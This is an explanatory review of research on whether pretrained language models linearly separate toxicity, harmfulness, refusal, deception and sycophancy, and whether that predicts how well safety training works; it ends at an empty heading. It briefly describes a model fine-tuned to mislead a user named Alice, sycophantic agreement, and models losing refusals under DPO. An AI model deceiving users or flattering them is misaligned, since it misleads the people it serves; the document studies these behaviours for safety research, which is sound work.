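# Are deception, harmful intent and refusal linearly separable in pretrained language models?

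## What it means for a model to separate a concept

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Developers build it in two stages. In pretraining, they train the network on an enormous body of text to produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to act as an assistant. In post-training, they turn the base model into a chat model, which they often release under the label "instruct". They usually do this by fine-tuning it on example conversations and then optimizing it for human preferences or with reinforcement learning. Developers do much of their safety training in this second stage, such as training the model to decline dangerous requests.

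How well safety training works may depend on what the model learned in pretraining. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) reports that when small models were pretrained on more toxic text, toxicity became easier to read from their activations and easier to suppress afterwards. If the same were true of deception or harmful intent, a developer could inspect a base model to predict how well safety training would work. Whether it is true depends a good deal on what "easier to read" means.

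### Activations, probes and directions

As a model processes a prompt, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at every layer for every token. Researchers usually record it from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer adds to and passes on. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studies mid-sized models whose activations have between 3,584 and 5,120 coordinates.

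A linear probe is a classifier that takes an activation x and returns a score:

score = w·x + b

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the model's activation vector x by a weight, then adds up the products and an offset b. Researchers fit the weights w and the offset b to labelled examples without changing the language model. A concept is linearly separable in a model when such a probe accurately tells apart positive and negative examples that were not in its training set.

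The simplest way to find a suitable w is to subtract one average from another:

direction = (mean activation of positive examples) − (mean activation of negative examples)

This is the difference-in-means direction. Logistic regression, the other common method, may give a somewhat different w because it depends on how widely the examples scatter, but the score has the same form.

Suppose a model's activations had only two coordinates, with a mean of (2, 1) for harmful prompts and (0, 1) for harmless ones. The difference in means is w = (2, 0), an arrow along the first axis. Putting the boundary halfway between the two means, at (1, 1), requires an offset of −2, so that the score there is zero. A new prompt with the activation (1.8, 3) scores 2 × 1.8 + 0 × 3 − 2 = 1.6, so the probe flags it as harmful. Another, at (0.3, −1), scores 0.6 − 2 = −1.4 and is classified as harmless. The score depends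 only on position along w, so the second coordinates don't affect it, even though both are well away from the average of 1.

Calling a prompt harmful requires a threshold on the probe's score, so researchers mostly report the AUC (or AUROC), which doesn't require one. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two harmful prompts score 1.6 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.9 and −1.4, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. When both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, Tsatsos shows that AUC = Φ(g/√2), where g is the gap between the two means in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A gap of one standard deviation gives an AUC of 0.76, two give 0.92 and three give 0.98. When the AUC is already near 1,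 a small change in it can therefore mean a large change in separation.

Cosine similarity compares two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes. In the toy model, adding (2, 0) moves the average harmless prompt from (0, 1) to (2, 1), the position of the average harmful prompt. Ablation instead removes the activations' component along the direction, which turns (2, 1) into (0, 1).

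### When the direction tracks phrasing

Now suppose that every harmful prompt in the training set began with "How do I" and no harmless one did. The means and the direction are the same as before, and the direction still separates the two means. But the first coordinate may now represent the opening words instead of harmfulness. In that case, "How do I boil an egg?" lands near (2, 1), scores 2 and is flagged as harmful, while "Explain the best way to rob a pharmacy" lands near (0, 1), scores −2 and is classified as harmless.

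Setting aside a fifth of the prompts for testing would not expose the mistake, because those prompts share the quirk. Telling the two detectors apart requires prompts that break the link between phrasing and harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes real probes for malicious requests that perform very well on familiar data but fail badly on unfamiliar data. Tsatsos used the same subtraction to build a direction for the label "starts with 'How'", as a comparison for his direction separating unsafe from safe prompts.

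### Four claims and the evidence each needs

A claim like "the model represents harm linearly" can mean several things, and researchers can easily prove one of them and then write as if they had proved another.

The most modest claim is that **a probe can read the concept in the base model**. To support it, the probe must score well on held-out examples, and better than a classifier given only the words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, treats showing that information is present as a proper use of probes. A probe's failure does not show that the concept is missing, because the model may encode it in a form that a linear classifier cannot pick up.

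A further claim is that **the chat model keeps the same direction** as the base model. To test this, researchers have to run both models on the same prompts and compare them at the same layer. They can measure the cosine similarity of the two models' directions, and they can test forward transfer by applying the base model's probe, unchanged, to the chat model and comparing it with a probe trained on the chat model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) make both comparisons for truth in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*.

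A low cosine between the base and chat models' directions is weak evidence that a base-model probe has stopped working. Suppose that, in the toy example, post-training moves the harmful mean from (2, 1) to (2, 3) and leaves the harmless mean at (0, 1). The chat model's direction is then (2, 2), which is 45 degrees from the old one, a cosine of 0.71. The old probe still scores the harmful and harmless means at 2 and −2, as it did before post-training.

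Neither comparison shows that **the model uses the direction to produce behavior**. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this as a main limitation of probing, since researchers train the probe separately, after training the model. He describes an experiment in which a linguistic property was constant in the training data, and so of no use for the model's task, but a probe still learned to predict it. To show that the model uses a direction, researchers have to steer along it or ablate it and measure what the model then does. But Barez and colleagues point out that a model may behave the same after an ablation because it holds the same information elsewhere, and that a steering vector that works may be changing several features at once.

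The claim that matters most for alignment is that better separation makes later training work better. Testing it requires several base models that differ in how well they separate the concept, the same later training for all of them, and a measurement of how they behave afterward, so no measurement on a single model can support it. Belinkov noted in 2021 that experiments training one architecture on different datasets were lacking, and that probing had so far led to few improvements in the models themselves. Li and colleagues used this kind of design to study toxicity. However, adding toxic text to a corpus changes more than the geometry of one concept, so a model might become easier to detoxify because of some other change that accompanies better separation.

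Barez and colleagues list judging alignment or safety from probing results among the inappropriate uses of probes. That seems right for a probe result on its own, but separation might still statistically predict alignment across many models.

### Toxicity, harm, refusal, falsehood, deception and sycophancy

**Toxicity.** Li and colleagues take their definition from Perspective API, a service that scores online comments and will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that people would probably leave the conversation. A person who sees only the comment can usually apply this definition, and often a single word is enough. In the benchmark of *Critical Perspectives* (2023), 52% of the 34 examples that the service rated toxic contained a profanity.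 That figure overstates how well profanity indicates toxicity, because the benchmark includes harmless sentences with swear words to test whether the service misjudges them, and much hateful text contains no offensive word. Still, toxicity is a property of the text itself, so it is directly visible in a pretraining corpus.

**Harmfulness and refusal.** A request is harmful if answering it would help cause harm, whether or not the model answers. Refusal is the model's act of declining a request. In a well-behaved chat model the two nearly always occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but a model can comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

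In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two concepts using harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room. They appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm. The right answer is "No", which is also how a refusal begins. Steering along a harmfulness direction pushed the chat models toward "Certainly", while steering along a refusal direction still produced "No".

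**Falsehood and deception.** "The city of Seattle is in France" is false no matter who says it or why. Deception means saying something you believe is false in order to mislead, so it depends on what the speaker believes and wants. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They distinguish it from error and from saying known falsehoods without intent to deceive.

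One of their examples is a model that researchers fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. This misleads Alice, but the model is probably executing a trained response, as an opossum does when it plays dead, rather than trying to change what Alice believes, as a poker player does when bluffing. The transcript would look the same in both cases. Anyone labelling it needs to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, and current models may not always have settled beliefs or goals.

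**Sycophancy.** A sycophantic model agrees with a user, or gives up a correct answer, because of what the user said and not because of evidence. Suppose a user writes "I'm certain the answer is yes" and the model replies "yes". If it would have said "no" to a user with the opposite opinion, the reply is sycophantic. If it would have said "yes" to anyone, it is just an answer. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, build their measure on this counterfactual:

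S = log₁₀[(P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ)]

P₊ is the share of prompts on which the model gives a chosen answer when the user leans toward it, P₋ is the share when the user leans away from it, and τ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A model that answers "yes" 60% of the time when the user leans toward yes and 30% when the user leans away has S = log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. S is zero when the user's leaning makes no difference.

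*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) defines sycophancy differently. It counts only questions that the model answers correctly both before and after the options are swapped, and measures the share of them on which a stated wrong opinion changes the model's answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises the possibility that, under either definition, part of what looks like deference to the user is a general tendency to update on whatever the prompt contains. This would be the case if the same false claim also swayed the model when it came from another source.

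A sycophancy label depends on both the text and the model, whereas a toxicity label depends only on the text. To assign a sycophancy label, researchers have to run the model a second time with the user's opinion changed. The same prompt can be a positive example for a chat model and a negative one for its base model. Researchers who skip the second run and label any response that agrees with the user as sycophantic risk training a probe that detects whether the user stated an opinion.

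### Controls

Comparing a probe's trained direction with random ones is the check that takes the least computation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that distinguish test prompts from ordinary use with an AUC of at least 0.7. Random directions gave AUCs near 0.5 at every layer of six models. Their average must be 0.5 by symmetry, because reversing a direction turns an AUC of 0.8 into 0.2. But the individual values also clustered tightly around 0.5, which shows that an arbitrary direction would not have separated the prompts as well as the trained one did.

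To test the fitting procedure, experimenters shuffle the training labels, refit the probe and check whether it still scores above chance on the real test labels. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), where the probe predicts whether a medical answer is correct, shuffling cut the AUC from between 0.71 and 0.77 to an average of 0.488 across all layers. At the best layer, one shuffled probe still reached 0.622, so studies that try every layer and report only the best may overstate their results.

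The collapse is not enough to support that paper's conclusion that the probe detects correctness rather than spurious structure. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and the wording as well as the link between the labels and the concept, so the performance of a probe that detected only the phrase "How do I" would collapse too. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) says more cautiously that the control tests whether performance depends on the match between labels and activations rather than on label balance or the fitting itself.

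Most researchers keep their probes linear because a more flexible probe can memorize its labels more easily. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) showed this with a stricter test than shuffling the labels. It gave every word in the vocabulary a random but fixed part of speech, so a probe could solve the task only by memorizing words. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about the language model.

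The text-only baseline goes directly at the phrasing problem. It is a classifier trained on the same prompts and labels, with word counts in place of activations. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) provides a clear case, a probe that sorts texts into ten emotions:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0 |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Word-count classifier | 54.6 |
| Best probe on activations | 63.6 |

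Against chance or shuffled labels, the probe looks like a triumph. Against word counts its lead is nine points.

A probe can beat the baseline on one dataset by using cues that word counts miss, so the last control is to test it on data that was written or collected differently, not on a random split of the same dataset. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* leaves whole types of scenario out of training. Tsatsos holds out whole groups of prompts and also tests on separate public datasets. His training prompts come from a dataset whose writers used the same alarming words in safe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and unsafe ones, such as "How can I kill a person?"

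## Toxicity: more toxic training text, clearer separation, easier detoxification

Developers usually filter toxic text out of a pretraining corpus, which leaves few examples of toxicity. Li and colleagues guessed that a model might therefore represent toxicity poorly, using a direction that overlaps with the directions of more common concepts. Researchers call this kind of overlap superposition.

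### Superposition and entanglement

A space with d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions. A language model represents many more features of text than its activations have dimensions, so some of the features' directions must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates this with small networks that had two dimensions to store five features. When the features were always present, a network stored the two most important ones in separate dimensions and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent from 90% of the inputs, the network stored all five as directions arranged in a pentagon. Overlap does the most harm when the overlapping features occur together, so it does less harm when features are rare.

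Li and colleagues measure how badly a single feature suffers from this. If vᵢ is the unit vector for feature i, its entanglement is its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

An entanglement of 0 means the feature is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as at least one of them. The measure uses the absolute value because opposite directions also interfere with each other. Pushing activations toward one pushes them away from the other.

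A model can separate one feature more clearly from the others by crowding those others together. Suppose three features lie in a plane. If they are evenly spaced, their lines are 60 degrees apart and each has an entanglement of cos 60° = 0.5. If one is at 0 degrees and the other two are at 80 and 100, the first feature's entanglement falls to cos 80° = 0.17, but that of the other two rises to cos 20° = 0.94.

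However a model arranges its features, it can't get the largest entanglement below a floor known as the Welch bound. For N features in M dimensions, with N greater than M, the bound is:

largest entanglement ≥ √[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

For N unit vectors in M dimensions, the squared cosines of all N² ordered pairs, including each vector paired with itself, sum to at least N²/M. For 12 features in 4 dimensions, that is 144/4 = 36. The 12 self-pairings contribute 1 each, which leaves at least 24 for the other 132 pairs, or an average of at least 0.182 per pair. At least one pair must reach the average, so the largest cosine in absolute value is at least √0.182, or about 0.43.

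### The toy experiment

Li and colleagues chose 12 and 4 to match their toy experiment. They generated training text with three cyclic Markov chains, which are rules for choosing the next symbol given the current one. The chains shared an alphabet of four symbols, and each could produce four distinct sequences, for a total of 12 sequences that each counted as a feature. They then trained four-layer transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with residual streams four numbers wide. They varied how much less text one chain supplied than the others, and trained 10 networks with different random seeds on each mixture. They used linear probes to find the feature directions.

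The features of the two chains with plenty of training text had an average entanglement of about 0.8. This is far above the lower bound of 0.43, so the networks spread their feature directions much less evenly than the bound allows. The features of the chain with little text were even more entangled, but their entanglement dropped sharply as Li and colleagues added text from that chain, until it was close to the other chains' average.

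This is good evidence about scarcity in a very small network. It shows a rare feature becoming as clearly separated as the other features, but not that being more common makes a feature clearer than the others. Li and colleagues also leave open how the effect depends on the number of features and the width of the network.

Overlap between features may sometimes help. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that the interference strengthens the signal. Toxicity tends to occur with anger and profanity, so overlap between their directions might help a model recognize toxicity. Steering along the toxicity direction would then affect all three.

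### Pretraining on 4chan

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained models with the design of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Their clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and their toxic text came from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. They kept the amount of C4 constant and varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, training two models with different random seeds at each share.

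Li and colleagues held the clean text constant, so the more toxic corpora were also larger, rising from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. A difference between models could therefore come partly from the extra training. They checked for this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Among models trained on equal numbers of tokens, accuracy ranged only from 31.2% with no toxic text to 32.8% with 20% toxic text. They didn't run the same check on toxicity.

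The base models got steadily better at recognizing toxic text as the 4chan share of their training data rose. Li and colleagues tested this by showing a model four worked examples and then asking it whether a new text was toxic. The result agrees with *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), in which removing the most toxic 9% of a large corpus slightly lowered a model's score for identifying toxic text, by about 1%, and lowered its score for generating toxic text by about 18%.

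### What the probes found

Li and colleagues then tested whether the models' internal activations distinguish toxic text from non-toxic text. They used ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about 13 demographic groups, with human toxicity ratings. They ran 8,960 of these statements through each model and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another, and each model has 384 of them (24 layers with 16 heads each). For each head, the researchers trained a linear probe on four-fifths of the statements and tested it on the rest.

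Li and colleagues compared only the two extremes, the models with 0% and 25% toxic text. The probes were more accurate on average in the model trained on 4chan text (p = 0.0002), but the gain was small (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points). Li and colleagues put more weight on the 4chan model's larger group of highly accurate heads. That matters for steering, which works best when it changes only the heads that represent the concept well.

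The p-value comes from comparing the heads of two trained networks. It doesn't measure how much the gap would vary if someone pretrained both networks again, and two seeds per mixture are too few to estimate that variation well.

Li and colleagues did not report a text-only baseline. This matters less for a comparison of two models than it would for a single model, because both were given the same ToxiGen texts, including any giveaway wording. ToxiGen also focuses on implicit hate speech, much of which contains no slurs. The 4chan model may still have learned more about what certain words signal, but learning that is a large part of learning the concept of toxicity.

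They also trained new probes on a different dataset of toxic comments and listed the 50 vocabulary tokens whose output vectors were closest to the best probe's direction. Among the 50, they counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and about 11 for the 4chan model.

Li and colleagues describe these results as a less entangled representation of toxicity, but they didn't measure entanglement in the larger models. Doing so would require a list of every feature the model represents, which nobody has. They measured probe accuracy, and a probe can be accurate along a direction that also encodes something else, such as informal style. They infer less entanglement from higher probe accuracy by analogy with the toy networks.

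### Detoxifying the models

The practical test was whether the models with more toxic pretraining were easier to clean up. Li and colleagues tried four methods:

- **Prompting:** they told the model to keep its output respectful and free of toxic content.
- **Steering:** they used inference-time intervention, a form of steering that acts on the outputs of selected attention heads. They changed 30 heads, at a weak, medium or strong setting.
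- **Supervised fine-tuning:** they trained the model on general instruction data.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO):** they trained the model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

They gave each model 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. To measure each method's effect on the model's general ability, they computed its cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. The exponential of the loss is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so a loss of 2.60 corresponds to about 13 tokens and 3.23 to about 25.

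| Method | ToxiGen, 0% toxic data | ToxiGen, 10% | Real Toxicity Prompts, 0% | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
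| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 10% model was more toxic than the clean one on both sets of prompts before treatment, but less toxic on both after every treatment. Prompting, which doesn't involve a probe or a direction, barely changed the clean model's score on Real Toxicity Prompts but nearly halved the 10% model's.

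Comparing the two models at the same steering strength slightly favors the 10% model, because the same setting raises its loss more. Strong steering brings its loss to 3.23, against 2.88 for the clean model. A fairer comparison uses rows with similar loss, such as medium steering of the 10% model (2.85) and strong steering of the clean model (2.88). At those settings, the 10% model is still far ahead on ToxiGen, at 8 against 20, but the two are about level on Real Toxicity Prompts, at 14 and 13. With weak steering, the 10% model has a modest advantage on Real Toxicity Prompts as well, reaching 20 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model reaches 20 at a loss of 2.72.

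The advantage from steering is large on ToxiGen and much smaller on the other dataset, perhaps partly because Li and colleagues trained their head probes on ToxiGen texts. The lowest score in the table, 2.63, may be misleading. That model, with a loss of 3.23, has become much worse at predicting ordinary text, and garbled output could score as harmless.

They also compared their approach with two earlier methods that label the pretraining text with its toxicity and then ask the model for non-toxic output. These methods reduced the ToxiGen score to 22 and 19, but left the Real Toxicity Prompts score at 28 and 30, with losses of 2.71 and 2.73. The 10% model with weak steering was less toxic than both on both datasets, and had a lower loss.

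### Why fine-tuning and DPO differ

Under supervised fine-tuning, toxic pretraining data changed the final scores by only a little: less than 2 points on ToxiGen and just over 2 on Real Toxicity Prompts. Under DPO, it changed them by 11 and 17 points, with an extra loss of only 0.02.

One plausible explanation is that supervised fine-tuning only gives the model answers to imitate, while DPO also gives it answers to avoid. A model that distinguishes toxic from harmless text more clearly could learn more from that contrast. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

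Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found a similar pattern for refusal. They trained copies of a partly pretrained one-billion-parameter model on different text for the last part of pretraining, then put every copy through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which Li and colleagues also used. After fine-tuning, the copies that had finished pretraining on safety text and on ordinary web text scored within about a point of each other on refusal, general capability and instruction following. DPO then lowered the web copy's refusal of harmful requests by 32 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24. This difference appeared only when the safety text came last.

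A developer who tested those two copies after fine-tuning would have thought they were interchangeable. Lu and colleagues looked at behavior and did not probe for harmfulness or refusal, so their result doesn't show that better separation protected the safety copy. It does make the contrast in Li and colleagues' table seem less likely to be due to chance.

### Is separation the cause?

Li and colleagues credit the easier detoxification to a better internal representation of toxicity. Their results across the six mixtures fit this explanation only loosely. Steered toxicity on ToxiGen fell as the 4chan share rose to 10%, then increased again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. DPO followed a similar pattern, with ToxiGen scores of 33.9 at 5% toxic data, 27.5 at 10%, 26.9 at 15% and 29.3 at 20%. However, the models' ability to recognize toxic text when asked kept improving up to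 25%.

Detoxification worked best near 10%, although the 25% model should have been the easiest to detoxify if recognizing toxicity were all that mattered. Linear separation may also have peaked near 10%, or it may have kept improving while the models became so likely to produce toxic text that steering could not offset this. Probing the four mixtures between 0% and 25% would help to decide, but Li and colleagues published probe results only for those two.

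The easier detoxification might also be due to 4chan's very recognizable style, since all the added toxic text came from that forum. A model could learn to associate toxicity with that style, and steering away from the style would then remove a lot of toxicity at once. Toxic text from many different sources might not have the same effect.

Other researchers have since tested the link between separation and steering more directly. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied six chat models on 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They measured separation with a signal-to-noise ratio:

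SNR = (distance between the two class means)² / (total variance of the positive examples + total variance of the negative examples)

They then measured how much the model's preference for the target answer rose as they steered harder. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across models, and it remained strong (0.74 across all models) when they controlled for dataset or layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar significant correlation across 36 datasets. However, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) cites work in which such estimates did not always match the effects of steering.

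These correlations support part of Li and colleagues' argument by showing that concepts that separate well tend to be easier to steer than concepts that separate badly. The argument also requires that increasing one concept's separation, by changing the pretraining data, makes that concept easier to steer. A correlation across concepts can't establish that, and Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that a third factor could be driving both of their measurements.

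Their paper also weakens the entanglement explanation. They built artificial activations in which they knew every feature's true direction. SNR correlated strongly with how close the estimated direction was to the true one (rank correlation 0.91), but not with the largest overlap between features (−0.01). That overlap is the largest between any two features in the whole set, whereas Li and colleagues defined their measure as the overlap of the target feature. Still, the result suggests that a concept can become more separable for reasons that have little to do with superposition.

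Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, offers a different account of what makes a concept steerable. He applied a model's output layer to its intermediate activations and checked whether the right answer came out. Across 24 families of simple concepts in five models, this check predicted the effect of steering well, with rank correlations from 0.86 to 0.91. At a middle layer of one model, steering had no effect on five tasks, even though small neural networks could recover the answers to more than 70% of the prompts in each task from the activations there.

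On this account, a direction has to align with words the model can produce. The word lists in Li and colleagues' paper suggest that their 4chan model's toxicity direction did this better, with 11 toxic tokens near it compared with 6. This evidence is weak, and Billa's concepts all have one-word answers, so the explanation is tentative. But it would explain how a one-point gain in average probe accuracy could accompany such large differences in steering.

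### How often a model needs to see something

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied the connection between frequency and linear representation for facts. Take the relation between musicians and their instruments. A model reads "Miles Davis plays the" and predicts "trumpet". Let s be the activation for "Miles Davis" and o the final activation from which the model predicts the instrument. Merullo and colleagues approximated the computation in between with a linear formula:

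o ≈ Ws + b

They estimated the matrix W and the vector b from eight examples of the relation. If the formula is accurate, it should also work for other musicians. To test this, they used the formula to edit a subject's activation so that the model would name a different object, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. They called the success rate of these edits causality.

They did this for 24 factual relations and counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training text. The two measures had a correlation of 0.82. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, for which they had checkpoints from throughout pretraining, it made no difference whether a relation reached the threshold early or late.

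A model can also recall facts that it doesn't represent in this way. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but causality for that relation was only 44%. A star and its constellation had appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average.

This fits the idea that a concept needs enough examples before a model represents it in a clean linear form. But it is a correlation, and facts that come up often may differ from obscure ones in other ways. The test also checks whether one formula maps many subjects to their objects, while a toxicity probe checks whether a direction separates two classes of text.

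The thresholds are counts, but Li and colleagues changed the count and the share of toxic text at the same time. Their 10% mixture contained roughly 2 billion tokens from 4chan, which would be only 0.02% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. If the count is what matters, a large web corpus may contain plenty of toxic text even after filtering, and adding more would achieve little. If the share matters, the result could carry over to large models. These possibilities can't be distinguished using models of one size and corpora of about 20 billion tokens, so it is hard to accept Li and colleagues' claim to have given a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data.

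Perspective API is closing, so their measurements will soon be impossible to repeat exactly. Anyone who trains new models will need another toxicity scorer, and should probably rescore the old models' output with it before comparing old and new.

### When filtering makes alignment easier

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) is the most direct challenge so far to the idea that a model must know a subject well to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford pretrained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on text with medical content removed, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The filtered models did no worse at this than models pretrained on unfiltered text.

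Rathi and Radford got much better results by replacing individual medical tokens with a placeholder than by removing whole documents. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as a model trained on unfiltered text, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

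They also trained linear probes to tell medical from non-medical tokens. The filtered models separated the two slightly worse than the unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models got bigger. So a filtered model was considerably easier to align even though its separation was no better, and probably slightly worse.

Rathi and Radford argue that this doesn't contradict the toxicity result. A model trained without medical words can identify a medical question just because it looks unfamiliar. Toxic remarks can't be identified this way, because they mostly consist of words that also appear in harmless training sentences. In support, they found that the filtered models had trouble telling neurology text from infectious disease text when both were unfamiliar.

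O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them that knowledge. To reconcile this with the toxicity result, they speculate that exposure to bad data helps with *propensities*, such as being toxic or trying to comply with harmful requests, but not with precise *knowledge*, which a model gets from a few documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) agrees with Li and colleagues on toxic data, but likewise expects filtering to remain useful for some material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

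Neither Rathi and Radford nor O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models on varying amounts of toxic text, so their findings narrow the claim but don't test the original result. Li and colleagues leave to future work whether the result extends to other features that matter for alignment. Deception and sycophancy look more like propensities than knowledge, so more examples might help. Dangerous requests are a mixed case, because a model may need to know some chemistry to recognize that a question about two household products is dangerous.

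Running the same experiment on deception would also be harder. Li and colleagues could add toxic text by including posts from 4chan, but no forum is an obvious source of deception, because the text alone often doesn't reveal which statements are deceptive.

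## Harmful web text: the clearest separation did not give the safest model

Li and colleagues varied how much toxic text their models were trained on. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) instead varied when a model starts training on text meant to teach it about harm. They measured how well each model separated harmful web pages from safe ones, and how often it gave harmful answers. The model with the clearest separation usually did not give the fewest harmful answers, although it should have if separation makes a model safer.

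The models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. Some had safety data in the mixture from the start (0%). For others, the safety data was added after the first 20% or 60% of training, which used only text rated safe. One last model was trained only on safe text throughout.

### The safety data

Sam and colleagues took their safety data from Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, who had scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). It comes in three kinds:

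- **Rewritten pages.** A language model rewrote harmful pages as lessons, podcasts or conversations that keep the facts and explain why the subject is sensitive. One original was a bare web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynchings were and how racism led to them.
- **Requests and refusals.** From pages that scored 4 or 5, a model wrote conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and explains why. Maini and colleagues also turned these conversations into short articles with a moral lesson.
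- **A marker token.** They inserted a special token, meaning "potentially unsafe content", at a random 5% of the positions in harmful text. They never inserted it in safe text.

Maini and colleagues tested the first two kinds by adding them one at a time. They gave each pretrained model the same instruction and safety training, then trained it further on school mathematics and counted how often it complied with harmful requests.

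| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8 |
| Pages scoring 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6 |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0 |

Removing the harmful pages made the model slightly worse. Similarly, in the 4chan experiment, the model with the cleanest pretraining data was the hardest to detoxify. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The gain from the added data is much larger than the loss from filtering, so it is better established. Before the mathematics training, both the standard and safety-pretrained models answered almost no harmful requests, so a developer who stopped testing there would have missed the difference.

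### Earlier safety data, slightly clearer separation

To measure separation, Sam and colleagues ran web pages through each model and recorded the final layer's activation at the last token. They fitted a logistic regression to 500 safe and 500 unsafe pages and tested it on other pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had labelled the pages by scoring them with Maini and colleagues' rubric.

The earlier the safety data started, the higher the AUC. The effect was slight without the marker token and clearer with it, and models trained with the marker from the start had the highest AUC. The same pattern held after instruction tuning.

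These differences are small. In the published plots, the base models have AUCs between roughly 0.78 and 0.82, and the instruction-tuned models between roughly 0.79 and 0.83. By Tsatsos's formula, an AUC of 0.78 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations between the average safe and unsafe page, and an AUC of 0.82 to a gap of about 1.3. Sam and colleagues refitted the probe with five random seeds, which shows how much the AUC varies between fits, but not how much it would change if they pretrained the models again.

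### The safest models

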